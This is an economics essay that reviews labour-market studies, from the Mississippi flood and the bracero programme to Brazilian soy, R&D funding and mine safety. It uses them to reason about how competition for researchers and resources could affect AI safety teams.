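India's National Rural Employment Guarantee Scheme, which began in 2006, offers each rural household up to 100 days of paid manual work a year. It reached about 53 million households in 2009–10, according to the IGC, an economic research centre. The government introduced the scheme in some districts earlier than in others. Imbert and Papp (2015), in *Labor Market Effects of Social Programs*, compared trends in the two groups and found that public hiring drew labour away from private employers and raised private wages, by about 5 percent in the IGC's summary. Poor households gained a good deal from the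 higher wages. The government did not choose the early districts at random, so the result holds only if both groups would otherwise have followed similar trends.

*General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* reports a large experiment that avoided that problem. A reform of the scheme's administration was introduced in random order across 157 sub-districts of 60,000 people each, and it made the scheme work much better. Private wages rose by about 6 percent, much as Imbert and Papp had found, but unlike in their study, there was no evidence that private employment fell. Days without work fell by about 7 percent.

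Private employers might have kept their workers for two reasons. Some of the extra labour may have come from people who would otherwise have been idle, which is one of the conditions under which Corden and Neary expect a boom to take nobody from other sectors. Employers in a village with few other jobs may also have been paying people less than their work was worth. When a better alternative appears, such an employer can raise wages and still gain from keeping everyone. An AI company that wants to keep its safety researchers can often afford to raise their pay too, unlike a charity with a fixed grant.

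### Planters who lost their workers

In 1927 the Mississippi broke through its levees in 145 places and flooded 26,000 square miles. Cotton planters in the region relied on Black labourers and sharecroppers, who could earn more in northern cities but faced high costs and considerable danger if they tried to leave. Hornbeck and Naidu (2014), in *When the Levee Breaks*, describe the wage that a planter had to pay as

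home wage = northern wage − a − m

Here a is the value to a worker of a planter's protection from white violence, and m is the cost of moving, spread over the years after the move. If the northern wage is 100, a is 20 and m is 15, the planter can keep his workers by paying 65 (100 − 20 − 15).

The flood reduced both a and m. Local planters effectively controlled the Red Cross camps, which held 45 percent of the Black population from the flooded areas of Mississippi, Louisiana and Arkansas. Guards beat people who tried to leave, and planters withheld food from those who refused to work. After that, few Black families trusted a planter's protection. They had also already lost their homes, so they gave up less by moving. If a and m both fall by half in the example, the planter has to pay 82.5 to keep the same workers. Planters also tried force, and could apply to the Red Cross to have workers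 sent back from the camps.

Hornbeck and Naidu compared flooded and unflooded counties in the same state that looked similar before 1927. Their sample has 163 counties in four states, all of which had a substantial Black population and grew a lot of cotton. The figures below are their estimates of how a completely flooded county changed relative to an unflooded one, after adjusting for geographic differences such as soil and distance from the river.

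| Change relative to unflooded counties | 1930 | 1940 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black share of the population | −13% | −15% | −14% |
| Value of farm machinery | −7% | +46% | +124% |
| Average farm size | +4% | +20% | +106% |
| Extra tractors per farm | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.62 |

Workers left within three years, but machines took much longer to replace them. The differences in machinery and farm size in 1930 could be due to chance. Planters at first bought mules and horses as well, and gave these up only in the 1950s, as mechanical cotton pickers spread. White people moved in as Black people left, so the total population hardly changed and planters had some replacement labour, though at higher cost.

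The flood also destroyed equipment, but planters replacing it with newer models probably doesn't explain the flooded counties' lead, which widened for decades. If it did, the lead should have disappeared as equipment wore out elsewhere. Hornbeck and Naidu also found little sign that counties close to other major rivers in the South developed differently without a flood. The estimates for 1970 deserve less weight than those for 1940, since many other things could have made the counties differ by then.

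Mechanisation did not obviously make the planters richer. If they had overlooked a profitable opportunity until the flood forced them to take it, the value of farmland per acre should have risen, but it did not. The planters mechanised to adapt to a loss they had tried hard to prevent.

### Growers who already had machines

In the 1960s, growers elsewhere in the United States adapted much faster. Until the end of 1964, an agreement with Mexico brought in seasonal farm workers known as braceros. The American government then ended the programme, excluding almost half a million workers, in the hope of improving wages and employment for Americans. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) tested whether this worked by comparing states that had relied on braceros to different degrees.

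The NBER Digest (2017), a bulletin that summarises economic research, reports that braceros had made up more than 20 percent of seasonal farm labour in six states and a few percent in another 17, while 23 states had none. Between 1964 and 1969, average farm wages rose by about 14 percent in both groups of states that had employed braceros and by about 21 percent in the states that had not. If losing braceros had forced growers to compete for American workers, wages should have risen fastest in the six most dependent states.

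Clemens and colleagues could not distinguish the effect on wages or employment from zero. Their data were precise enough to reject the wage rise that standard theory predicts when growers keep the same machines and crops. Growers instead mechanised the production of tomatoes, sugar beets and cotton faster than before, and moved towards crops that needed less labour. American seasonal workers did not noticeably move between states in response, so migration is unlikely to have hidden a rise in wages.

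The available technology probably explains much of the difference in speed. Growers could already buy machines for harvesting canning tomatoes in 1964, but the Mississippi planters of 1927 had to wait decades for a practical cotton picker. Employers short of safety researchers could likewise turn quickly to AI agents that already did the work well, but they would have to wait if those agents still had to be developed. A wait as long as the Mississippi planters' would span many generations of AI models.

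Mechanisation also changes how one should measure the damage. The end of the bracero programme would look much worse for farming if judged by the number of workers than by the size of the tomato harvest. Similarly, a fall in the number of safety researchers could overstate the loss of research if machines took over part of the work.

Like farmers who change crops, a safety team that cannot hire enough people may choose automated tests over work that requires someone to read hundreds of transcripts. It could publish as many results as before while learning less about the problems that most need human judgement. This loss would be less visible than the one in farming, where shoppers can see when a vegetable disappears or becomes expensive.

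Mississippi and the bracero states are two cases from one country and do not establish a general law. In *Time to Accumulate*, a study of the Great Migration of Black Americans out of the South, Yang (2024) writes that there is still limited evidence that scarce labour stimulates economic development.

### When farms need fewer workers

New technology can also reduce the need for farm workers before other employers try to hire them. Brazil legalised genetically engineered soy in 2003. The plants survive a herbicide that kills weeds, so farmers can spray a field instead of ploughing it. Brazilian soy farms used 29 workers per 1,000 hectares in 1996 and 17 in 2006. Over roughly the same period, many maize farmers began growing a second crop each year, which requires more labour on the same land.

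*Agricultural Productivity and Structural Transformation* (Bustos, Caprettini and Ponticelli, 2016) used these two changes to study how farming affects industry. It compared over 4,000 municipalities using estimates of how much the new techniques could raise yields given each one's soil and weather, which do not depend on its factories. Comparing places by how much soy they grew would be misleading, because growing factories might draw workers away and push farmers towards soy, which needs fewer of them.

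In municipalities where the potential gains from soy were largest, agriculture's share of employment fell, manufacturing employment grew faster and manufacturing wages declined. Each 1 percent rise in output per farm worker that came from soy lowered agriculture's share of employment by 0.16 percentage points and raised manufacturing's share by about as much. In 2000 the average municipality had 38 percent of its workers in agriculture and 10 percent in manufacturing. A 10 percent rise of this kind would change those shares to about 36.4 percent and 11.6 percent. Where the potential gains from maize were largest, farms instead used more labour, industrial employment fell and wages grew faster.

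Both techniques made farming more productive, but they relaxed different limits. In the model of Bustos and colleagues, a technique that makes each worker more productive reduces the demand for farm workers if

σ < land's share of the value of farm output

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily land and labour can replace each other. Suppose a farm has a fixed 1,000 hectares. If each worker can look after 35 hectares, the farm needs about 29 workers. If new seeds let each worker look after 58, it needs only about 17, and extra workers would have no land to work on. If extra workers could still add a lot by tending the same land more closely, σ would be higher, and the farm might hire more people because each had become more productive. A second harvest has an effect similar to adding land, so it increases the demand for workers.

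Compute could limit AI research the way land limits farming. If the number of chips is fixed, tools that let one researcher run twice as many experiments might free some researchers for other work, including safety. But if the number of chips grows as fast as the tools improve, companies may want as many researchers as before, or more. The soy result is therefore not a general reason to expect more productive capability research to free researchers.

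Workers also have to be able to reach the new jobs. About a third of the adjustment in Brazil came from people moving to other municipalities, and the rest from people changing occupation within their own. The extra farm income did not noticeably increase local employment in services. Bustos and colleagues suggest that this is because many landowners live elsewhere and spend their money there, so what Corden and Neary call the spending effect occurred outside the area.

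### What the released workers did to innovation

*Industrialization without Innovation*, by Castro-Vincenzi, Monras and colleagues, found that regions more exposed to the new soy gained industry as soy workers moved into factories, but that manufacturing productivity in those regions grew more slowly than elsewhere. This contrasts with economists' traditional expectation that a larger manufacturing sector will bring more innovation.

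Most of the people who left farming had few formal skills, so they went mainly into the manufacturing industries that needed the fewest. These industries did little research. As they grew, they also needed some skilled staff, which made skilled workers more expensive for firms that wanted to innovate. In an earlier version of the paper, Bustos, Castro-Vincenzi and colleagues used social security records to measure how much labour went into innovation. They found that the expanding industries drew workers away from innovative jobs in industries that did more research.

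A large supply of one kind of worker thus made another kind scarcer. The same could happen in AI if many new programmers entered the field and companies used them to build products. Each product team would need a few experienced people to lead it, and some of the best candidates might be doing safety research. The field would then grow while safety teams lost the people who were hardest to replace.

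This is the agricultural case most like the diversion of safety research, because the work that suffered was research that benefited more than the firm paying for it. But the comparison is between regions, so some of the lost innovation may have moved to other parts of Brazil. Unlike many safety groups, innovative firms also had a reason to bid for the same workers, because they could sell what they developed.

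### The missing price signal

Farmers respond to a shortage of workers because they sell what the workers produce. Bustos and colleagues' model expresses the link in one line:

Pₐ · MPLₐ = w = Pₘ · MPLₘ

MPL, the marginal product of labour, is the output that one more worker adds. P is the price of that output, w is the wage, and the subscripts stand for agriculture and manufacturing. Employers pay each worker what that extra output sells for, and the wage is the same in both sectors, as in Corden and Neary's model.

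Suppose a tomato picker harvests 200 tons in a season and a ton sells for $100. The picker's work is worth $20,000 to the grower before other costs. If many pickers leave and the smaller harvest pushes the price up to $130, the same work is worth $26,000. Growers can now offer each picker up to $6,000 more to come back, or spend that money on a machine. The higher price gives them a reason to do so even if nobody measures the shortage or persuades them that tomatoes matter.

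When workers become scarce, a grower has a reason to pay more even if the crop's price does not rise. A single Brazilian municipality, for example, is too small to affect the world price of soy, as Bustos and colleagues assume. But with fewer workers on a fixed amount of land, each one who remains usually adds more tons to the harvest, and the grower earns money from each ton.

Most safety research has no market price to use as P in the equation. Finding out how a future model might deceive its developers could benefit nearly everyone, but there is no market where all those people pay for it. If three of a group's ten researchers leave, the work of the remaining seven may become more valuable to the public without earning the group any more money. Its budget grows only if a funder or manager notices the gap and decides to fill it. Wages across the AI industry may rise, but they reflect what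 researchers are worth to all the employers who bid for them, so they attract people to AI research in general and offer no extra reward for choosing safety.

Customers pay for some safety work, such as monitoring, and a developer that cannot release a product until it is tested will pay more for testers when they are scarce. Accidents can also increase demand for safety research, but only after the damage has occurred. A shortage is most likely to persist in work that protects the public from harms that have not happened yet and that no customer expects to bear alone.

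A market price for safety work would not necessarily bring the researchers back. American farm wages rose while Mexicans continued to leave farming, and growers who lost the braceros relied more on machines and different crops than on higher pay. But crop prices did help growers judge the replacement. They could compare the cost of a harvester with the value of the tomatoes it picked, and stop using it if it did badly. A safety group that replaces an experienced researcher with a cheaper method has no sales figures it can use to check whether the method misses dangers the researcher would have found.

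## Scientists, engineers and teachers when another field pays more

Training a physicist or an engineer takes years, so when one employer suddenly wants many more of them, most have to come from other employers, and the competition raises pay across the field. The US government has created such surges in demand several times by expanding large research programmes for defence, space and energy, which it later cut.

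### More money for the same scientists

Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, points out that research spending can rise without any increase in research, because it is the number of researchers multiplied by the cost of each one. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used national survey data on earnings from 1968 to 1994 to estimate how much federal research money ended up as higher pay. David and Hall (2000), in *Heart of Darkness*, build on his estimates and report that each 1 percent rise in federal research spending raised the pay of scientists and engineers by 0.22 percent in the short run.

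Pay rose most in the occupations the government was hiring for. Between 1980 and 1984, a military build-up raised federal research spending by 11 percent relative to the size of the economy. Romer reports Goolsbee's estimates that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 percent. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Postrel, 1999) notes that civil, mining and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, got no such rise. A general boom in engineering is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

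Suppose a country has 100 researchers, each paid $100,000, and the government pays for 36 of them, roughly the US government's share of American research spending in the mid-1990s. The government raises its budget by 10 percent, from $3.6 million to $3.96 million. Pay rises by 2.2 percent to $102,200, so the government can afford 38.7 researchers. About $79,000 of the extra $360,000 goes on raises for its existing 36 researchers. It spends the rest hiring 2.7 researchers away from other employers, who are left with 61.3 of their original 64. The country still has 100 researchers, and their combined pay has risen by $220,000.

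When one employer grows, the loss to other employers depends on how much of the field that employer already funds. The government funded about 60 percent in the late 1960s.

| Government's share of researchers at the start | Change in other employers' researchers | Change in other employers' spending |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.8% | +1.3% |
| 36% | −4.3% | −2.2% |
| 60% | −11.4% | −9.5% |

In the first row, other employers spend more than before but have fewer researchers. An AI company's safety budget could likewise grow while its safety team shrank. The last row probably overstates how many people would move. In David and Hall's model, pay responds more strongly when the growing employer already has most of the field's researchers, so more of the money would go into raises.

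Goolsbee concludes that conventional estimates of what public research money achieves may be 30 to 50 percent too high. If the usual method credits a programme with 100 extra projects, the true number would be between 67 and 77. Goolsbee says that "a significant fraction" of the money went into salaries, which is a weaker claim than Postrel's that most of it did. He measured pay, not research, so the loss of research at other firms is an inference, and it holds only as long as few new scientists enter the field.

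### Slow growth in the number of researchers

American universities were slow to produce more scientists and engineers. Romer found that the country awarded about as many bachelor's degrees in engineering in 1995 as in 1981. The number in computer science was also about the same, although personal computers and the internet had arrived in between. He suggests that universities had little reason to make room for more science students because they were already committed to employing teachers of other subjects, and that students knew too little about pay to respond to it. When his assistant asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for information, none sent figures on the distribution of their graduates' salaries, while seven of ten business schools did so in their first reply.

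Immigration increased the supply more quickly. The number of doctorates in natural science and engineering rose from about 12,500 a year in 1986 to 19,000 in 1995, and foreign students accounted for more than two thirds of the increase. Young people also respond more to pay than older people do. During the dot-com boom, computer scientists' pay rose by 12 to 15 percent relative to engineers', and the number of computer scientists in their twenties moved more with the business cycle than the total did, according to the National Academies' *Workforce Trends in Computer Science* (2018).

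*Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti, 2025) measures how the number of inventors in a field changes with what they can expect to earn there. It uses American patents from 1970 to 2019, with the stock-market value of a field's patents per inventor as a stand-in for expected earnings. When that value rose by 10 percent, the number of inventors in the field rose by only 1.4 percent. Since 1996 the figure has been 0.7 percent, perhaps because research has become more specialised and it is harder to move into a new field.

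Changing employers within a field takes less retraining than changing fields, so a safety team whose pay falls behind could shrink well before higher pay brings new people into the field. But not everyone would leave at once. Lehr presents evidence that American firms have some monopsony power over their inventors, meaning they can pay less than a competitive market would without losing them all.

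Large firms may also have a reason to hire researchers they do not especially need. In Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues' model, an established firm hires partly to make researchers too expensive for possible competitors, which they call defensive hiring. Fewer new firms appeared where established firms spent more on research, especially in industries where higher pay attracted the fewest additional researchers. Other barriers to entry could also produce this correlation. A safety group would have to pay the higher wages even if no firm meant to exclude it.

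High pay eventually enlarges the field. From Goolsbee's results, David and Hall infer that the effect of federal spending on pay falls from 0.22 percent to about 0.10 percent after a few years, as more people train or immigrate. The new researchers also remain after a boom ends, when other employers can hire them for less. This is the best reason to think an AI boom could help safety research in the long run, since some of the people it attracts may later prefer to work on safety.

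Later cohorts may not make up for the whole loss. David and Hall calculated that if the government pays for 36 percent of research, higher government spending would leave other employers with more researchers than before only if a 1 percent rise in pay brought more than 3 percent more people into research in the long run. They call their calculations conjectural, but 3 percent is far above the 0.14 percent that Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues estimate for inventors, even allowing for the different measures. Research output can still grow if other employers don't regain all the researchers they lost. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, found that larger American budgets for non-defence research led to more innovation and higher business productivity in the long run.

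### Which people finance takes

Counting the people who leave a field can be misleading, because researchers differ greatly in how much they produce. Suppose ten of a field's 100 researchers make ten discoveries each and the other ninety make one each, for a total of 190. If ten researchers leave, the headcount falls by 10 percent, but the field loses 10 discoveries (about 5 percent) if they are from the less productive group and 100 (more than half) if they are the ten most productive.

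Economists have argued for years about which of these losses banks and investment funds cause in science. Before the 2008 financial crisis, 20 to 30 percent of the graduates who went straight into work from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Harvard, Yale and Princeton took jobs in finance. In *Innovating in Science and Engineering or “Cashing In” on Wall Street?*, Shu (2016) linked MIT students' grades to their first jobs and later patents to study the quality of those who left science.

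Shu found that among MIT science and engineering students who graduated between 1994 and 2008, those with grades one standard deviation higher (roughly the step from an average student to one in the top sixth) produced 40 percent more patents. About 9 percent of the classes of 2006 to 2008 took a first job in finance, but students with grades one standard deviation higher were 3.9 percentage points less likely to do so, a drop of almost half. Among 462 top performers in an American mathematics competition, the winners were also less likely than the others to work in finance and more likely to do research.

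Shu's explanation is that finance and invention reward different skills. Grades in the final year, when students take their most specialised courses, predicted patents best. Finance seemed to reward general analytical ability and social skills, and its recruits were more likely to have played varsity sports or joined a fraternity or sorority.

The attraction of finance could also cause low grades. A student who plans to work at a bank may see no point in studying thermodynamics closely, so someone who could have been a good engineer would look mediocre in the university's records. To test this, Shu looked at students who were already at MIT when the crisis wiped out many finance jobs. First-year students became more likely to choose science or engineering, but the change involved only 3 to 4 percent of the class, and those who switched had arrived with below-average academic records. Students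 further along showed no such shift. Shu concludes that any diversion of talent probably happens around the time people enter college. The test cannot fully isolate the effect of finance, because the recession made most other jobs scarcer too.

*Finance as a Magnet for the Best and Brightest* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from data on employment and output. It compares manufacturing industries across countries that deregulated their financial sectors at different times. After deregulation, skilled employment, productivity and output grew more slowly in the industries most dependent on skilled workers than in those that needed fewer of them. This is what one would expect if finance had hired those workers away.

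Both results could be true. A chip factory needs many competent engineers who will never patent anything, and losing them can harm it even if the best inventors stay. One study also covers a single, very selective university, while the other covers whole industries. Patents are also an incomplete measure of what a scientist contributes.

The comforting part of Shu's result may not apply to AI safety research, because it depends on the better-paid field requiring different skills. Capability research and safety research both need people who can train large models and design experiments on them, so a company hiring for capability research has good reason to recruit the best safety researchers.

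### Teachers hired in recessions

Schools compete for staff with employers who want many of the same general abilities. *Weak Markets, Strong Teachers* (Nagler, Piopiunik and West, 2020) tested whether better jobs elsewhere reduce the quality of teaching. It used records of more than 30,000 Florida public school teachers and measured each teacher's quality by how much the teacher appeared to raise pupils' test scores. A recession at the start of a teacher's career served as a natural experiment because it made other jobs scarce for reasons unrelated to the individual.

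Teachers who entered the profession during recessions were more effective than those who entered at other times. Nagler and colleagues explain this with a standard model in which people choose the occupation that offers them the most. Some people who would teach well take better-paid jobs in good years, and more of them apply to schools when a recession makes those jobs scarce.

Schools might also choose more carefully when they have more applicants, but that would not change the conclusion much, because it would be another way a weak job market improves teaching. According to the Fordham Institute, an education think tank, differences in the teachers' recorded characteristics or in the classes they taught do not explain the result, and many of the recession recruits kept teaching after the economy recovered. A temporary change in the outside job market can therefore have a lasting effect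 on the quality of a profession.

If a school fills every vacancy with a weaker teacher, its staff numbers don't show the loss. Similarly, an AI safety team could keep all its posts filled during a boom while the people it most wanted to hire went elsewhere. The main limitation of the evidence on teachers is that it relies on test scores, which, as Holmstrom and Milgrom argued, do not measure everything a good teacher does. Hardly anyone has even a comparable measure for safety research.

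### People who accept less pay

Some people stay in a field because they like the work or believe in it. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern studied firms that let their researchers publish and follow their own interests. If scientists value this freedom, such firms can pay less. But these firms may also benefit from hearing about discoveries early and share some of that gain with their staff, which would raise pay. A simple comparison of salaries mixes the two effects and can hide how much pay scientists give up for this freedom. According to Shu's summary of a later version of the paper, postdoctoral biologists were willing to give up better pay for the chance to do independent research. Shu suggests that a similar taste for science may have kept the strongest MIT students out of finance.

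A preference of this kind reduces the effect of outside pay but does not eliminate it. Suppose a researcher would give up a quarter of her salary to work on safety. If her safety job pays $240,000, she stays as long as her best alternative pays less than $320,000. She stays when rival pay rises from $280,000 to $310,000, but leaves when it reaches $330,000. A group of committed people may therefore seem unaffected by outside pay for years and then lose several members quickly.

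Stern's evidence is about freedom to do science, which is different from a wish to protect the public. In AI, the two motives may lead researchers to different employers. A researcher who wants to follow her own ideas may have more freedom at a large company with plenty of chips than at a safety group with few, especially if the company lets her publish.

### When a pandemic made one subject urgent

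In 2020, a large part of medical science switched to studying COVID-19 within months. Scientists had reasons beyond pay to change subject, since the need was obvious, funders had money for the work and journals wanted the papers. Riccaboni and Verginer (2021), in *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research*, measured how research output in other subjects changed.

They sorted 3.4 million life-science papers from 2018 to 2020 into about 19,000 fields. In the main comparisons, they counted a field as close to COVID-19 if more than 5 percent of its papers dealt with the disease. They gave more weight to papers in frequently cited journals. Before the pandemic, output grew at about the same rate in both groups of fields. The percentages below, calculated from their estimates, compare 2020 with 2019.

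| Kind of paper | Fields close to COVID-19 | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | +82% | −3% |
| Papers that list a grant | +32% | −28% |
| Papers on clinical trials | +122% | −33% |

Total output in other fields hardly fell, but it had grown by about 25 percent the year before. If it would otherwise have grown as much again, it ended up 22 percent lower than it would have been, though one year of earlier growth is a weak basis for that estimate. Total output dipped in May and then returned to its earlier level, but papers on clinical trials and papers with grants had not recovered by December.

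Competition from COVID-19 research was not the only cause. Hospitals shut out many researchers, and a record 160 clinical trials were suspended because of the pandemic in April 2020 alone. Some details in PubMed, the database that Riccaboni and Verginer used, are also added by hand months after publication, so the figures for late 2020 may be too low. The clearest sign of diversion is that papers closely related to COVID-19 were disproportionately funded by grants that had already appeared in papers before 2020, and so could not have been awarded for work on the disease.

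Counts of papers may also understate the loss, because many papers published in 2020 probably reported work done before the pandemic. A drop in safety research could likewise take a year or more to appear in published papers, but it would appear much earlier in the number of projects that teams start.

### The cost of changing subject

Scientists who move to a new subject often do less influential work there, which researchers call the pivot penalty. They know less about the subject, and its specialists may not know or trust them. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science (2026)* examines American scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues before relations between the two countries worsened. These scientists had more trouble getting funding and tended to change topics. Other scientists cited their work less for a sustained period, and changing topics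 was associated with lower citation impact. But those who stayed closest to their old topics lost more funding. A move can make sense for a scientist's career even if it makes the research less useful to others.

The penalty appears even among people with little reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots (2026)* found that applicants to doctoral programmes were less likely to be admitted if they were changing field. A recommendation from someone who published in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of this disadvantage. Students who had changed field were less likely to graduate than others and no more likely to produce exceptional work, which is evidence against the idea that a few outstanding successes make up for outsiders' higher failure rate. But both studies measure success largely by citations or publications, which may undervalue work that is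 slow to gain recognition in a new field.

Moving into AI safety is probably harder than moving out of it. A safety researcher who moves to capability research can often use the same tools and models, so most of what she knows remains useful. A physicist or biologist who replaces her has to learn a new subject and find colleagues in it. If a team replaces two experienced researchers with such newcomers, its research may take years to recover, even though its headcount is unchanged. Experienced colleagues who can train and recommend newcomers would shorten the delay, but they are also the people other employers most want to hire.

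## Workplace safety when output becomes more valuable

Managers can take resources from an AI safety team without cutting its staff, by moving its chips or its members' time to work that customers pay for. Mine owners face a similar choice when metal prices rise. A miner can spend an hour digging ore or checking the roof of a tunnel, and a higher price makes only the digging more valuable. American mines have had to report their injuries to the government every quarter since 1983, so economists can study how safety changes when prices change.

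### Short of money or short of time

Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, describe a mine owner who tries to make this sum as large as possible:

p·q − κ·A − R·E

p is the price of the metal, q is output and A is the number of accidents. Each accident costs the owner κ, for example through higher insurance premiums and the extra pay that miners demand for dangerous work. E is safety equipment and R is the cost of financing it. Accidents rise with output and fall with safety equipment and training, but training takes miners away from production.

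When the price of metal rises, the owner produces more, so miners work faster and in less stable ground. The owner also cuts training, because the metal that could be mined in each hour of training is now worth more. Both changes cause accidents. But the higher price also improves the owner's finances, which lowers R and pays for more equipment. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger, but it predicts that accidents fall if the owner receives a windfall from elsewhere, because the owner buys more equipment while the value of an hour's digging stays the same.

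*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) mentions two safety measures that illustrate the difference. Synthetic hoisting cable recoils less than steel cable when it breaks, but it costs more. A speed limit of four miles an hour for forklifts, which the aluminium company Alcoa introduced on one production floor, requires almost no spending but slows the work. A firm short of money may go without the cable. A rich firm with more orders than it can fill can easily afford the cable, but it has a strong reason to drop the speed limit.

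Suppose that stopping work for an hour to inspect a tunnel saves a mine owner an average of $12,000 in accident costs, and that the mine would have produced $10,000 worth of metal in that hour. The inspection is worthwhile. If the price of the metal rises by 50 percent, the lost hour costs $15,000 and the inspection is no longer worthwhile, however much cash the owner has. The equal-value rule applies here too, with miners' time as the scarce resource.

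Improving safety can mean losing a lot of output. In *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues studied coal mines after a disaster at another mine nearby, which made owners expect future accidents to cost them more. In the second year after a disaster, accident rates at mines in the same state were 18 to 80 percent lower, and productivity was 11 percent lower. At the values economists usually place on lives and injuries, the lost output was worth about two and a half times the gain in safety.

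### What happened in American metal mines

Charles and colleagues compared the world prices of 16 metals from 1983 to 2015 with the records of about 1,750 mines. These prices often changed because of events far from any American mine. When the Soviet Union broke up, for example, Russia sold large amounts of aluminium abroad and the price of aluminium fell, while other metals were hardly affected. The United States produced less than a tenth of the world's supply of almost every metal in the study, so no single mine could have changed the price. The estimates below show how a mine changed in the quarter after the price of its metal rose by 1 percent.

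| Measure | Change after a 1% price rise |
|---|---|
| Hours worked | +0.33% |
| Number of injuries | +0.14% |
| Injuries per full-time worker | +0.15% |
| Severe injuries | +0.05% |
| Safety violations at routine inspections | +0.13% |
| Violations involving high negligence | +0.05% |

If the estimate also holds for large changes, doubling the price would raise the injury rate by about 11 percent, from the average of 1.9 injuries per 100 full-time workers each quarter to 2.1. Future prices had no effect on current injuries, which makes it less likely that prices and injuries just happened to follow similar trends.

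Mines worked longer hours when prices rose, which would cause more injuries even if every hour were as safe as before. Charles and colleagues therefore also measured injuries per full-time worker, and this rate rose too. However, they estimated that the number of injuries rose by less than the number of hours, which would imply that the rate fell. Both estimates can be right, because many quarters had no injuries and the method for including them can shrink the estimated rise in the count. Still, the finding that each hour became riskier is less certain than the finding that injuries increased, because it depends more on such statistical choices.

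New workers explain part of the increase. After a 1 percent price rise, injuries rose by 0.15 percent among miners with less than six months at the mine and by 0.05 percent among those who had been there longer. Excluding the new miners probably leaves out some injuries caused by safety cuts, since the mine may have reduced their training. Injuries from falls and from contact with machinery also rose, which Charles and colleagues see as a sign of poor maintenance or precautions. This is weak evidence of either, because tired miners also fall more often.

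The inspections are better evidence because inspectors visit underground mines four times a year and surface mines twice, whether or not anyone has been hurt. They found more violations after prices rose. Inspectors have more to find at a busier mine, and the study did not adjust the number of violations for hours worked. But they also judged more of the violations to involve high negligence, meaning the operator should have known about the danger and had no good excuse. This suggests managers took less care, although the effect is small. Miners themselves had little financial reason to rush, since few earned piece rates and Charles and colleagues found no sign that bonuses followed metal prices.

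### A windfall from another mine

To separate the effect of having more cash from the effect of more valuable output, Charles and colleagues looked at companies that mine several metals. If a company owns a gold mine and a silver mine and the price of silver rises, the company has more cash to spend on the gold mine, but an hour of digging gold is worth no more than before.

The test covered 336 mines belonging to 79 companies. Injuries at a mine rose by 0.12 percent when the price of its own metal rose by 1 percent, and fell by 0.02 percent when the average price of the metals from the company's other mines rose by 1 percent. The decrease was about the same when only the company's mines in other counties were counted, where the company was less likely to be moving miners between sites. The price of a randomly chosen metal that the company did not produce had no effect on injuries.

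The price of silver only roughly measures how much cash reaches the gold mine, so the gap between 0.02 and 0.12 does not show that money matters only a sixth as much. The company might also move safety managers from the booming silver mine to the gold mine, where their time is now relatively more useful. Charles and colleagues consider this consistent with their account, but it would mean the gold mine became safer partly because the silver mine lost some of its safety staff.

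Higher prices raised injuries more at mines with easier access to cash. A 1 percent price rise increased injuries by about 0.07 percent at mines whose owner had no others, and by 0.16 percent at mines in larger groups, which could draw on cash from elsewhere. The difference just misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but it fits the theory, because extra cash does little for a mine that already has enough.

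### Firms that run short of cash

Cohn and Wardlaw studied more than 25,000 American workplaces between 2002 and 2009, most of them outside mining. When a firm's ratio of debt to assets rose by one standard deviation, injuries at its workplaces were 5.6 percent higher the following year. Later debt did not predict earlier injuries, so the injuries probably did not cause the debt. Cash holdings, however, showed no clear link with injuries once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time.

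Cohn and Wardlaw also used three events that changed how much cash firms had. In 2004 the American government let companies bring home foreign profits at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. In 2007 and 2008 the credit crisis hit firms with a lot of debt coming due. Changes in oil prices changed how much cash oil companies had for their non-oil businesses. In each case injuries fell when firms had more cash or rose when they had less. An increase in cash flow of one standard deviation would reduce injuries by 8 to 12 percent, though Cohn and Wardlaw had to estimate how much cash each event involved.

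The tax change is the best of the three tests because the two groups of workplaces had similar trends beforehand, though its effect became statistically uncertain in one version that matched workplaces within industries. In the credit crisis test, injury rates at the affected firms were already moving differently from those at other firms, and the oil test had only 150 affected workplaces at 19 firms. Because the three events are unrelated, the agreement between their results is stronger evidence than any one of them.

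Cohn and Wardlaw argue that safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits arrive slowly and serious accidents are too rare for managers to measure what it achieves. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers in 2005, and federal investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. Higher costs may have a similar effect. Davies, Park and Stansbury (2024), in *Minimum Wages and Workplace Injuries*, found that a 10 percent rise in the minimum wage raised injury rates by 11 percent in Californian labour markets fully exposed to it.

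These findings are compatible with the results from the mines. Cohn and Wardlaw's three events changed how much money firms had without making an hour's work at the affected workplaces much more valuable. A rise in the price of the metal a mine produces gives the firm more money and also makes an hour's work more valuable. In metal mining, the higher value of output had the larger effect.

### Accidents, or reports of accidents

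Workers do not report every injury, and they may report more in good times, when losing a job matters less. Boone and van Ours (2006) tested this in *Are recessions good for workplace safety?* with data from 16 rich countries. When the unemployment rate rose by 1 percent (from 5 to 5.05 percent, say), non-fatal accidents fell by 0.32 percent. Fatal accidents, which are very hard to hide, fell by only 0.03 percent, an effect that could easily be due to chance. The link with non-fatal accidents was also stronger in countries with low unemployment benefits, where workers had more to lose. Boone and van Ours conclude that booms change how many accidents workers report but have little effect on safety itself.

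Records from Austrian factories support part of this account. *Recessions are bad for workplace safety* (Boone, van Ours and colleagues, 2011) found that workers who had reported an accident in the past year were about 20 percent more likely than average to lose their jobs in a given month. Workers reported fewer moderate accidents when their firm was dismissing more people, but severe accidents showed no such effect.

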